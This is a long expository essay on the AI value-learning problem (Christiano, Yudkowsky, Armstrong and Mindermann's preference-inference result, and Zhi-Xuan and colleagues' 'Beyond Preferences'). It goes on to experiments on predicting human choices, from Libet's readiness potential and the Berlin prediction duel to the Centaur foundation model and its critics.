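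*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks what a faithful model would include. Its author is less charitable when hungry, so a modeller might leave hunger out, but our hunger is also part of why we sympathise with hungry people. Including or omitting it is a moral decision that the modeller makes before the simulated person begins to think. Because T has no limits, H could in principle include the whole body, but someone would still have to record that body and decide what surroundings to put it in. Christiano did not think his definition was an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

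### The person who comes out

One reader of Christiano's proposal worried that a person confined with a question for the rest of her life might become mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she could create a pleasant environment and a community to work with. These comforts might change her too. Another objection was that she could put off the question forever while enjoying simulated pleasures. Christiano accepted that her values might change in other ways. For example, if she discovered that she existed only in a hypothetical situation, she would probably change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

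If a model of the daughter reflected for a thousand years and concluded that nobody owes anything to a parent, it is hard to see why that should be what the daughter wants on the night she is lying awake. Yudkowsky doubted whether today's Fred would recognise a Fred who had spent years learning about the world, and he advised people helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. This rule works for the diamond example, but it limits reflection on hard questions, where a person needs it most. Asking the daughter to agree to each step might not help either, since she could accept every small change and still be appalled by the result.

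Selfish wants raise a different problem, because a copy's selfish wants are about the copy, not the original. If people's values are partly selfish, the simulated daughter may use her position to benefit herself instead of the real daughter. If Chernyshevsky was right that people always act from self-interest, she would have to do so.

The result may also depend on the order in which she reflects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter values her job at 7 and caring for her mother at 6. Talking to a nurse would double the value she puts on caring, and reading a memoir by a woman who regretted resigning would lower it by 3. If she talks to the nurse first, the value of caring rises to 12 and then falls to 9, and she resigns. If she reads the memoir first, it falls to 3 and then rises to 6, and she keeps her job. She has learned the same things in both cases, so there is no single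 answer to what she would want if she knew them. A program could report both answers and how likely each order is, and Yudkowsky would count the difference as spread. The report would describe her accurately, but it wouldn't tell her what she really wants.

Different people may also reach different conclusions, however long they reflect. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that everyone would converge on a single moral theory. His proposal therefore weighs how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so that a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's basic norms determine little of their moral views, and that their surroundings and competition for status determine much of the rest. Some people may want to protect their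 present views from further reflection, and extrapolating what they would want after more reflection would go against that wish.

Disagreement between people is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted to find out what humankind wants, but it doesn't show that one person's will can't be defined. Christiano's definition avoids this problem by starting from one person. The choice of person is then very important, and one reader asked what would happen if it were Hitler.

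### One choice, three creatures

We could infer a person's wants from her behaviour instead of imagining a wiser version of her. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Economists who study revealed preference similarly infer wants from purchases. But people make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether we could learn what a person wants and how she errs at the same time.

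An agent can be described by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the rewards into behaviour. R and p fit the agent's behaviour π when p(R) = π. An observer sees only π. If a man takes the cakes and leaves the folly, at least three pairs of R and p fit his behaviour.

| Creature | Worth of cakes | Worth of folly | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational lover of cakes | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth most |
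| Perfectly perverse lover of folly | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever is worth least |
| Creature with no wants | 0 | 0 | Takes cakes, whatever they are worth |

Watching him for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all three versions still fit. For the rational version, we can again give 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and he picks the highest number. For the perverse version, we reverse the numbers and he picks the lowest. For the version with no wants, we make every number 0 and use a planner that lists what he does.

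All three descriptions predict the man's choices perfectly, so this result doesn't prevent us from predicting them. But it matters to someone who wants to help him, because the descriptions differ on what would help. If the first is correct, more cakes would please him. If the second is correct, he would be better off if somebody else chose for him. If the third is correct, nothing we do makes any difference to him.

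When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any sensible account of a person, reversing the signs of both her wants and her planner adds very little to the program, so simplicity can't be used to choose between the two accounts. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that a realistic account would be longer than any of the three in the table, because it would have to specify exactly what mistakes she makes. For example, it would have to include quirks like one found in an experiment where people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, someone who always preferred the simplest description would reject the realistic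 one.

There may still be a fact about what a person wants, even if their behaviour doesn't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing as if he has that pair. Alice matches his bet. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step referred to, could tell which explanation was right. This would be hard to do with a human brain, but it suggests that a good enough simulation could reveal what a person wants when behaviour alone can't.

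### Assumptions about people

People judge one another's wants every day, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. In 1997, the psychologists Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik showed toddlers an adult who looked delighted by broccoli and disgusted by crackers. When she held out her hand for food, 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli, although they preferred crackers themselves. Children of 14 months mostly gave her crackers. The older children took a happy face as a sign of liking, without considering that she might be acting against her own preferences.

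Many programs assume that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value, and so usually picks the better one. If a man chooses cakes over folly nine times out of ten, the formula implies that he values cakes more by ln 9, or about 2.2. This assumption rules out the possibilities that he wants the opposite of what he usually picks or that he wants nothing. But it treats every mistake as a random slip. If a smoker lights up nine times out of ten, the formula implies that he values smoking over not smoking by the same 2.2, even if he has been trying to stop for years.

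*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) also allowed for temptation. In its example, a man walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If he had wanted a doughnut from the start, he would have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. A program that assumes that temptation grows as a treat gets closer can therefore infer that he would rather have eaten at the café.

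More recent work also gains precision by assuming more about people. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) takes the payoffs as known and infers only a person's attitude to risk. Even then, several attitudes may fit the person's behaviour. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people compare two options one feature at a time and then combine the results. The resulting models predicted people's judgements about which patient should receive a kidney at least as well as earlier models did.

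Modest assumptions can narrow down what a person might want, but they have to be nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a very small error in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred wants. Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A program that treats the usual choices as a mistake will infer different wants from one that treats them as a sensible wish to avoid regret, and the choices alone can't show which program is right.

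### Doing without preferences

A machine could be dangerous even if it inferred a person's wants correctly. If she pursues them imperfectly, a machine built to satisfy them as fully as possible does better by making her decisions for her. Dostoevsky's narrator feared something close to this from the Crystal Palace. Armstrong and Mindermann point out the danger, and admit that their mathematics does not yet include anything like self-determination.

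In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that preference is not an adequate definition of human values. He defines them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, its running estimate of how much reward to expect. This fits what researchers know about dopamine. But if a Parkinson's drug raises a patient's estimate of the reward from gambling, the definition seems to make gambling one of his values, even if he hates what he is doing.

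In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject three assumptions they attribute to most researchers who try to make AI serve people: that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI should therefore aim to satisfy them. People often form preferences by reasoning about what they value, in terms such as "honest" or "cruel" that both describe and judge, and a ranking of options leaves out that reasoning. One daughter may resign out of love and another from fear of what the neighbours will think. Both could rank their options the same way, but a good friend would advise them differently.

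Their alternative is to hold an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as that of a general assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A good doctor, for comparison, tells her patient the truth, asks for his consent and keeps his secrets. She can do this without trying to satisfy all his preferences or knowing how he would rank every possible future. Similarly, an assistant could help the daughter find out about paid leave and tell her honestly what her mother's illness is likely to involve, without first deciding whether she most wants to resign.

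This approach is safer when a system is wrong about what someone wants, because she can correct it and still makes the decision. But an assistant still has to interpret her requests, and "Get my mother out!" is as incomplete as it was before. People who disagree about values may also disagree about what an assistant should do, so the problem of convergence returns, though they may agree more easily on an assistant's duties than on what is good in life. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) still want to represent what people value, but with richer models than a utility function or a ranking. So they object to one kind of formula for a person's wants and leave open whether a better one could capture them.

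## Experiments on people whose choices are being predicted

An observer can predict what a person will do without working out what she wants. Researchers have tried this in laboratories, using brain recordings or a player's earlier moves in a game. Others have told people that science can predict their behavior, or given them some idea of what they will do, and observed how they responded. These latter experiments bear on the claim of Dostoevsky's narrator that people who saw the formula for their desires would stop desiring.

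### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow electrical change begins over the top of the head a second or more before people move of their own accord. They called it the readiness potential. It measures only a few millionths of a volt, and other brain activity usually hides it. Researchers therefore record many movements, line up the recordings at the start of each movement, and average them.

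In 1983, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues compared the timing of this signal with the moment of decision. Five people flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot move round a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. The potential began about 550 milliseconds before an unplanned movement, and the urge came about 350 milliseconds later (Lavazza, 2016, *Free Will and Neuroscience*). Many readers concluded that unconscious brain activity settles what we do before we consciously decide. Libet himself thought that a person still had about 150 milliseconds to consciously stop the movement.

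People's reports of when they made a decision are not very reliable. William Banks and Eve Isham asked people to press a button and played a sound 5 to 60 milliseconds afterwards. People didn't notice the delay, but the longer it was, the later they said they had decided. They seem to have worked out when they decided partly from what happened next.

Later teams tried to predict single acts. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded individual neurons in 12 people. Using the activity of 256 of these neurons, they could predict a decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person reported making it. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues (2008) used a brain scanner to predict, several seconds ahead, whether people would press a left or a right button. They were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

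### Noise that looks like a plan

The averaging may have misled everyone about what the readiness potential is. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that activity in the brain's movement areas drifts up and down all the time, and that a person with no particular reason to move now or later moves when the drift happens to cross a threshold. In their model, the level of activity x changes according to

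change in x per second = I − kx + noise

where I is a steady push, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and k is a leak that pulls x back down. They set I at 0.11, k at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.298. Without noise, x would level off where the push and the leak balance, at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22, and the person would never move. With noise, x sooner or later crosses 0.298.

If we average x over the time before each crossing, we get a smooth climb because we have selected moments when x was rising. The average water level of a choppy lake in the few seconds before each wave breaks across the sea wall would also rise steadily, even if the waves were random. On this view, the decision comes only when x crosses the threshold, much closer to the movement than the start of the readiness potential is.

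Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by repeating Libet's experiment with random clicks. People had to press a button as soon as they heard a click. If activity drifts all the time, it should sometimes be near the threshold when a click arrives, and people should then respond faster. In the 14 people with usable recordings, the fastest responses followed a drift that resembled the readiness potential and began well before the click. The drift could not have been preparation for the click, because people could not predict when it would come.

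In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023), Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes accept that the model fits but think people have exaggerated the role of chance in it. The steady push alone takes x to 0.22, about three quarters of the way to the threshold. In their simulations, more than half of the movements came within five seconds, while the push was still raising x. They add that the evidence for random fluctuations is indirect, and that a build-up without randomness could explain the data in a similar way. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues found some support for real preparation. Recordings from different trials became more alike before people acted on their own initiative than before they acted on instruction, which is hard to explain if only noise leads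 up to the act.

So the readiness potential may be partly preparation and partly an effect of averaging, and its start no longer looks like good evidence of a decision that the person isn't yet aware of. The noise doesn't put the act beyond computation either, since Schurger and colleagues simulated that noise on a computer.

### Giving away a thousand dollars

Libet's participants had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment instead of another, whereas most arguments about free will concern choices that people make for reasons. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice. They recruited 20 people who were active in social causes and analysed the recordings of 18. The participants first rated 50 charities and campaign groups, some on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control. They then saw the causes in pairs and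 pressed a key for the left or the right one. In some blocks, the cause they picked could receive 1,000 dollars, while in others both causes could receive 500 dollars whichever key they pressed. A lottery decided which choices the researchers paid out.

| | Both causes get $500 | Chosen cause gets $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose | 0.99 seconds | 2.33 seconds |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 52% | 91% |
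| Average readiness potential | Clear | Not detected |
| People with a significant downward slope of their own | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

Failing to detect a signal doesn't show that it is absent, so Maoz and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the signal's presence with how well they fit its absence. By convention, a value above 3 supports presence and a value below one third supports absence. For the choices that mattered, the main analysis was inconclusive, giving 0.47 when the two causes had similar ratings and 0.97 when they had very different ones. Measuring the signal against a later baseline gave 0.332, just below the one-third threshold. An analysis of slopes gave stronger evidence of absence, at 0.09 and 0.31. Maoz and colleagues think the signal is most probably absent, but they acknowledge that it may just be much weaker.

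They do not claim that choices about the money arose without prior brain activity, or that consciousness played a larger role in them. Other brain activity must have led up to these choices, presumably activity that their electrode over the movement areas could not pick up.

The ratings predicted these choices much better than brain signals predict choices in most such experiments. When the choice counted, someone who had rated one cause at least four points above another on a seven-point scale chose it 99 per cent of the time, and even when the ratings were only a point apart, she chose the higher one 83 per cent of the time. When the choice made no difference, the ratings barely helped to predict it. Dostoevsky's narrator thought that no table could capture caprice, and these people's pointless key presses were indeed hard to predict from what they valued. But few people would say that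 those key presses were freer than the predictable choices, which expressed their convictions.

### Interrupting people

Another way to study intentions is to interrupt people without warning and ask whether they were about to move. Some earlier experiments like this had found a readiness potential just before the interruption when people said yes, which suggested that they could notice it building. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that these experiments had included people who could no longer stop themselves from moving.

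Researchers asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On some trials a tone sounded before they pressed. The students then had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. They answered yes on 27 per cent of these trials and no on 40 per cent, and were unsure on 9 per cent. On the remaining 24 per cent, they pressed the key within a fifth of a second of the tone, too soon to have stopped themselves.

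In the 20 students whose recordings showed a readiness potential, the signal before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers (Bayes factor 0.09, strong evidence of no difference). The signal was larger only on trials where the students failed to stop. When Gavenas and colleagues combined those trials with the "yes" answers, they reproduced the earlier result.

Gavenas and colleagues compared models of how the students decided what to answer. In the one that fitted best, activity drifts, and the person checks just after the tone whether it is still rising. If that is right, the answer to "were you about to move?" depends partly on what happens after the question. The students may instead have used a different signal. One rhythm over the part of the brain that controls the hand was weaker when they said yes, though the Bayes factor for that difference was inconclusive.

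### Looking back and looking forward

Most studies that claim to predict a choice from brain signals work backwards from the movement. The analyst lines up the trials at the moment of the button press and trains a program to tell left presses from right presses using brain activity at various times beforehand, such as one or two seconds. But a forecaster doesn't know when the press will come, or whether there will be one. The analysis also omits the occasions when similar brain activity faded without leading to a press.

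*Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) used a simulation to show how much difference this makes. A man walks along a line between two walls, stepping left or right with equal probability. Each wall has a lamp with a button, and he presses the button whenever he reaches the wall. But the power comes on only for rare, random instants, so the lamp usually stays dark. A trial ends when a lamp lights.

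If we look back from a flash on the left, we find the man near the left wall shortly before, because he had to get there. A standard program given his earlier positions could therefore tell left trials from right trials well above chance, long before the flash. But despite its good scores, the program could not predict the next flash from his current position. When he stands near the left wall, the power will probably not come on until he has wandered all over the room, so the next flash is as likely to be on the right.

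This means that a score above chance, with the trials lined up at the press, isn't enough to show that the brain signals in real studies contain information about the future, though they may. When researchers predict movements from scalp recordings as they happen, they get much less warning. Gavenas and colleagues cite an experiment that predicted movements about 0.62 seconds ahead on average, with 78 per cent accuracy, though the readiness potential starts more than 1.5 seconds before a movement.

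### A duel with a computer

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by setting up a contest in which a computer had to predict movements before they happened. They called it a duel in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of work by the same group, describes it in some detail.

Ten people took part. Each had a screen showing a light and a button on the floor to press with a foot. A player won a point if she pressed the button while the light was green and lost one if she pressed it after the light had turned red. She could press whenever she liked. Electrodes recorded the activity of her brain and calf muscle.

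In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise when a movement was coming. In the second and third stages, the program monitored the player's brain activity continuously and turned the light red when it detected signs that she was about to move. Players won about two thirds of the trials against the random light and about one third against the program.

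| What the player did | Result | Share of trials against the program |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed while the light was green | Won a point | About a third |
| Pressed after the light turned red | Lost a point | About 20% |
| Began to move, but stopped before pressing | No press | About 15% |
| Showed no sign of moving when the light turned red | No press | About a third |

The last row is difficult to interpret because the player may have been about to move and cancelled before her calf tensed, or the program may have been wrong. To find out which, the researchers had the program record the time of its prediction on 40 per cent of the trials but leave the light green, so the player went on until she pressed. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before she moved. Yet when the light turned red that early, players hardly ever moved. As *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* explains,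 this suggests that the program had detected real preparations to move, which the players then cancelled. The researchers also looked for a second electrical sign of preparation, separate from the readiness potential. They found it on the doubtful trials against the program but not when the light had turned red at random, so at least some of the doubtful trials were cancelled movements.

When the light turned red less than about 200 milliseconds before the calf tensed, players could no longer avoid starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before they reached the button. The researchers called this the point of no return. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett had estimated it at about 130 milliseconds in an earlier experiment, according to *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*. It probably varies from one movement to the next, and a test of ten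 people pressing a button with one foot can't determine it exactly. The limit also includes the time people need to see the light, so it might be different for someone who changed her mind without any signal.

The duel is evidence against the view that the start of the readiness potential commits a person to move. It also puts a player in the position of the contrapredictive agent, who does the opposite of what is predicted, which gives P = not-P. The red light in effect meant "You are about to press", and a player gained by making that false. Rummens and Cuypers had said that a predictor could beat such a person only by waiting until she had no time to react. In this experiment, the predictor had to wait until about a fifth of a second before she moved.

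The players' power to cancel may still have had earlier causes. Lavazza notes that brain activity also precedes a decision not to act, so someone might in principle predict the veto too.

### Trying to be unpredictable

A machine can predict people who are trying to be random without using brain recordings. In 1953 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a machine at Bell Laboratories that played a version of matching pennies, in which the player chose left or right and the machine guessed which. It recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether she had changed sides between them, which makes eight possible situations. For each situation it stored whether she had changed sides or stayed on the last two occasions. If she had done the same thing both times, it predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

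Shannon's colleague David Hagelbarger had built a larger machine on similar principles and kept the score. It won 5,218 rounds and lost 4,577, a win rate of 53.3 per cent. By chance alone it would have won about 4,898, give or take about 50. Luck hardly ever produces a lead of that size, but the machine was still wrong almost half the time.

In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program that predicted which of two letters a person would type next. People typed f and d in any order they liked, and the program guessed whichever letter had more often followed the same five-letter sequence before. It was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time for most people. One student held it to 50 per cent, and when Aaronson asked how, he said that he "just used his free will". Choosing the letters by coin flip would also have held the program to about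 50 per cent.

Aaronson couldn't beat the program, though he had written it. In principle, knowing a program's rule should be enough to beat it. Suppose a player has changed sides the last two times she was in a certain situation against Shannon's machine. It will predict that she changes again, so she stays and is certain to win. The machine's two records of that situation now differ, so next time it guesses at random, and her chance is even. If she stays again, it will predict that she stays the time after that, so she changes and wins. By alternating between certain wins and even chances, she would win three rounds in four. But she would have to keep track of all eight situations in her head while playing. Lewis and Richardson's objection to Scriven applies here, because a person who means to defy a formula must also be able to work out its prediction in time.

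People can get better at being unpredictable. In 1986 the psychologist Allen Neuringer asked people to produce random sequences of two digits on a computer, and showed them after each run how their sequence compared with a random one on several statistical tests. At first they did badly, but after a lot of practice their sequences matched random ones on those tests. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) found that people came closer to randomness when playing against an opponent than when asked to make up a random series. Unpredictability seems to be partly a skill, which people use when they have a reason to.

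### Hearing that the brain is predictable

Knowing that they are being predicted may matter more to people than the prediction itself. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias, with Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter, tested this in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014). Students at Georgia State University read about Jill, who lives in a future where neuroscientists can scan a whole brain. She wears a scanning cap for a month, and the scientists use her brain activity to predict everything she thinks and does with complete accuracy, including how she will vote. When she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last moment, they predict that too.

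More than 80 per cent of the students thought such a technology possible, and 87 per cent said that Jill still had free will. Most changed their answer when the scientists used the cap to alter her decisions as well as predict them. This supports the compatibilists' suspicion that people fear being controlled by someone else. But the students may not have fully accepted the story. David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols (2017) ran six experiments with similar stories and found that many readers still assumed a person like Jill could do something other than what the scientists predicted, which means those readers were not really judging a case of perfect prediction.

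A survey about Jill also can't show what people would do if they believed such things about themselves. Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler tried to find out in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). Thirty students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One said that scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the other was on a different subject. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The researchers told them that a fault would make the answers appear unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion pressed it less often, and so cheated more.

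The finding became famous, but later studies have given it little support. A replication for the Open Science Collaboration, a group that repeated 100 psychology experiments, did not reproduce it. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) tried five times, with 162 to 982 participants per attempt, and largely failed. They found it hard even to change participants' beliefs about free will. In 2023, Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments of this type, most of them unpublished. They found that reading that free will is an illusion slightly weakened people's belief in it, but found little evidence that it changed their behavior.

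Davide Rigoni and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment that comes closer to testing the claim that desire would cease. They gave people a similar text and then Libet's task. Those who had read that free will does not exist still pressed the button, but they had a smaller readiness potential than the others. This might mean that they put less effort into moving, but the experiment was small, and it is no longer clear what the readiness potential measures.

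These texts are a weak version of what the narrator had in mind, because someone who reads a page of Crick is told that some formula for her desires exists, but not what is in it.

### Hearing what one will do

Experimenters can seldom give people an accurate forecast of an important choice, so they have used substitutes such as recommendations. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (2004), Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann had experts recommend products that people had not been inclined to choose. Many people ignored the advice, and some moved further away from it, rather like the man in Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* who acts foolishly to defy those who plan his happiness.

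Forecasts can also make people more likely to do what was forecast. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman telephoned residents of Bloomington, Indiana, and asked some of them to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48 per cent said they would. In another group, which the charity asked without first seeking a prediction, 4 per cent agreed. When the charity later called the people who had made predictions, 31 per cent agreed. Making a prediction therefore raised the rate of agreement, though not to the level predicted. Because these people made the forecasts themselves, they may have wanted to keep their word.

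Bradley Turnwald and colleagues (2019) tested participants for a gene linked to how well the body copes with exercise, then gave them randomly assigned results. People told that they had the unfavourable version did worse on a treadmill than they had before, whichever version they really had. How long someone runs before giving up depends partly on will, and hearing an unfavourable forecast seems to have weakened it.

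Neither of the narrator's predictions fits these results very well. Nobody stopped wanting things altogether or went mad to prove a point. Some people resisted what they were told, while others drifted towards it. Grunberg and Modigliani's public forecaster would have to measure how strongly and in which direction each person reacts before she could publish a forecast that came true.

### A second and a month

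Even the slow choices in these experiments took only two or three seconds. The daughter took a month to decide to resign, and it is hard to see how Libet's method could work for her decision. Researchers average 40 or more wrist movements because a single recording is too noisy, but she will resign only once. If Bergson was right that a deep feeling never occurs twice, nobody could average over repetitions of the same decision.

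It is also unclear where a brain recording of such a decision should end. A wrist movement has a definite start, but the daughter might have decided to resign on the night her mother fell, during a meeting three weeks later, or only when she saw the letter on her desk and found that she didn't want to tear it up. If she decided gradually, there may be no moment of decision for a brain signal to precede. She could also take the letter back the next morning, so finding the point after which she can't stop a foot movement doesn't show when she can no longer reverse her resignation.

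The charity experiment suggests a better way to study a choice like hers. Its participants said what they cared about before they chose, and their answers predicted most of their choices. Researchers could ask many people with ageing parents what they value, follow them for several years, and see how many of those who later gave up work could have been identified from their earlier answers. If most could, that would show that a choice can draw on a whole life and still be predictable from a few facts about it. Failure to identify them would be harder to interpret, because the researchers might have asked the wrong questions.

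## Models trained on large records of human choices

Maoz and colleagues could predict people's donations because they had first asked them about the same causes. A general model of human choice would have to predict decisions without asking people questions prepared for each one. In 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich published a language model called Centaur, which they said could predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can put into words. Other researchers have used interviews to simulate particular people, or tried to forecast how whole lives would turn out.

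### Ten million key presses

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text and called the collection Psych-101. One transcript gives the instructions for choosing repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got 0, and so on. In other experiments people chose between gambles, remembered letters or picked the odd one out of three objects.

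The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model made by Meta with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. They left these unchanged and added 0.15 per cent as many new ones. They adjusted the new parameters for about five days so that the model gave higher probabilities to the keys people had pressed.

Centaur was trained on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. If a model gives probability p to the key a person presses, its score for that choice is −ln p, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and 0.5 scores 0.69. The comparison models were the original Llama and 14 specialist models from psychology and statistics, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

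| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from the training data | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions based on a law school entrance test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the specialist models did in every experiment but one. Its average score was 0.44, equivalent to giving a probability of 64 per cent to every choice people made. The specialist models averaged 0.56, equivalent to 57 per cent. This is a real improvement, but it is still far from predicting every choice with certainty, as the narrator's table of logarithms would.

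The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the specialist models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, but here one set of parameters had to fit everybody. Centaur was also larger than it needed to be. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained smaller models on Psych-101. One with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. Larger models were clearly better only on experiments outside the training data.

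### Whether Centaur ignores the task

Someone who has pressed B five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task is. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argued that much of Centaur's advantage over specialist models came from such patterns. Centaur outperformed those models even when given no task, and on other tasks it did worse than them when the record of earlier choices was removed.

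Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made a similar criticism. On the four tasks where Centaur did best, they tested it with the instructions removed, with everything removed except the keys pressed, and with the instructions replaced by an order always to output J. When the instructions were removed or replaced, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. With only the keys pressed, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

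The false order is a poor test of a model built to predict people. The transcript showed that the participant was plainly not pressing J every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. Centaur also scored significantly worse under all three changes, so it must have used more than the pattern of key presses.

Press coverage made the finding sound stronger. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers when told to choose option A, but Centaur was meant to predict what people chose, correct or not. The article also gave Centaur's accuracy as up to 64 per cent across a series of experiments, though that figure comes from a single game about predicting other players. Binz's team had not answered Live Science's questions by the time the article came out.

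Oh and Gobet tested the criticism on 27 experiments, using their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information. For example, guessing between two keys scores 0.69, where lower is better. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without the instructions, its advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.21, so it keeps 84 per cent.

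| What the model received | Share of its advantage that remained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases such as "some points" in place of details | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −26% |

So these models could do without most of the instructions, but they needed the record of what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. The negative numbers mean the models did worse than guessing. The earlier choices alone therefore can't explain the models' success. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much those choices help, though, because the low scores may be partly due to the altered texts looking unlike anything in training.

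Centaur's makers came closest to a reply when they tested the model on new data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, Psych-201, and ran Centaur on tasks outside its training data. It predicted people's behaviour better than the original Llama did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. Psychologists usually call an effect of that size small, but a model that had only memorised its training data would not show it.

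### Behaving like a person

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave quite unlike her when it generates the choices itself. Suppose a player chooses machine 1 through round 55 of 100, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses machine 2 from then on. The rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her 99 choices after the first. But if the rule is applied to its own previous choices instead of hers, it picks the same machine in all 100 rounds.

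Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur in this way on a game in which the better machine became the worse one halfway through. In some runs, Centaur never switched to the machine that had become better. For this game, they compared Centaur with a simple learning model rather than with people. In a second game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not reproduce this pattern. Binz's team had run the same game and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people did and explored to a similar degree. The two results are compatible, because a player can reach a similar total by playing differently.

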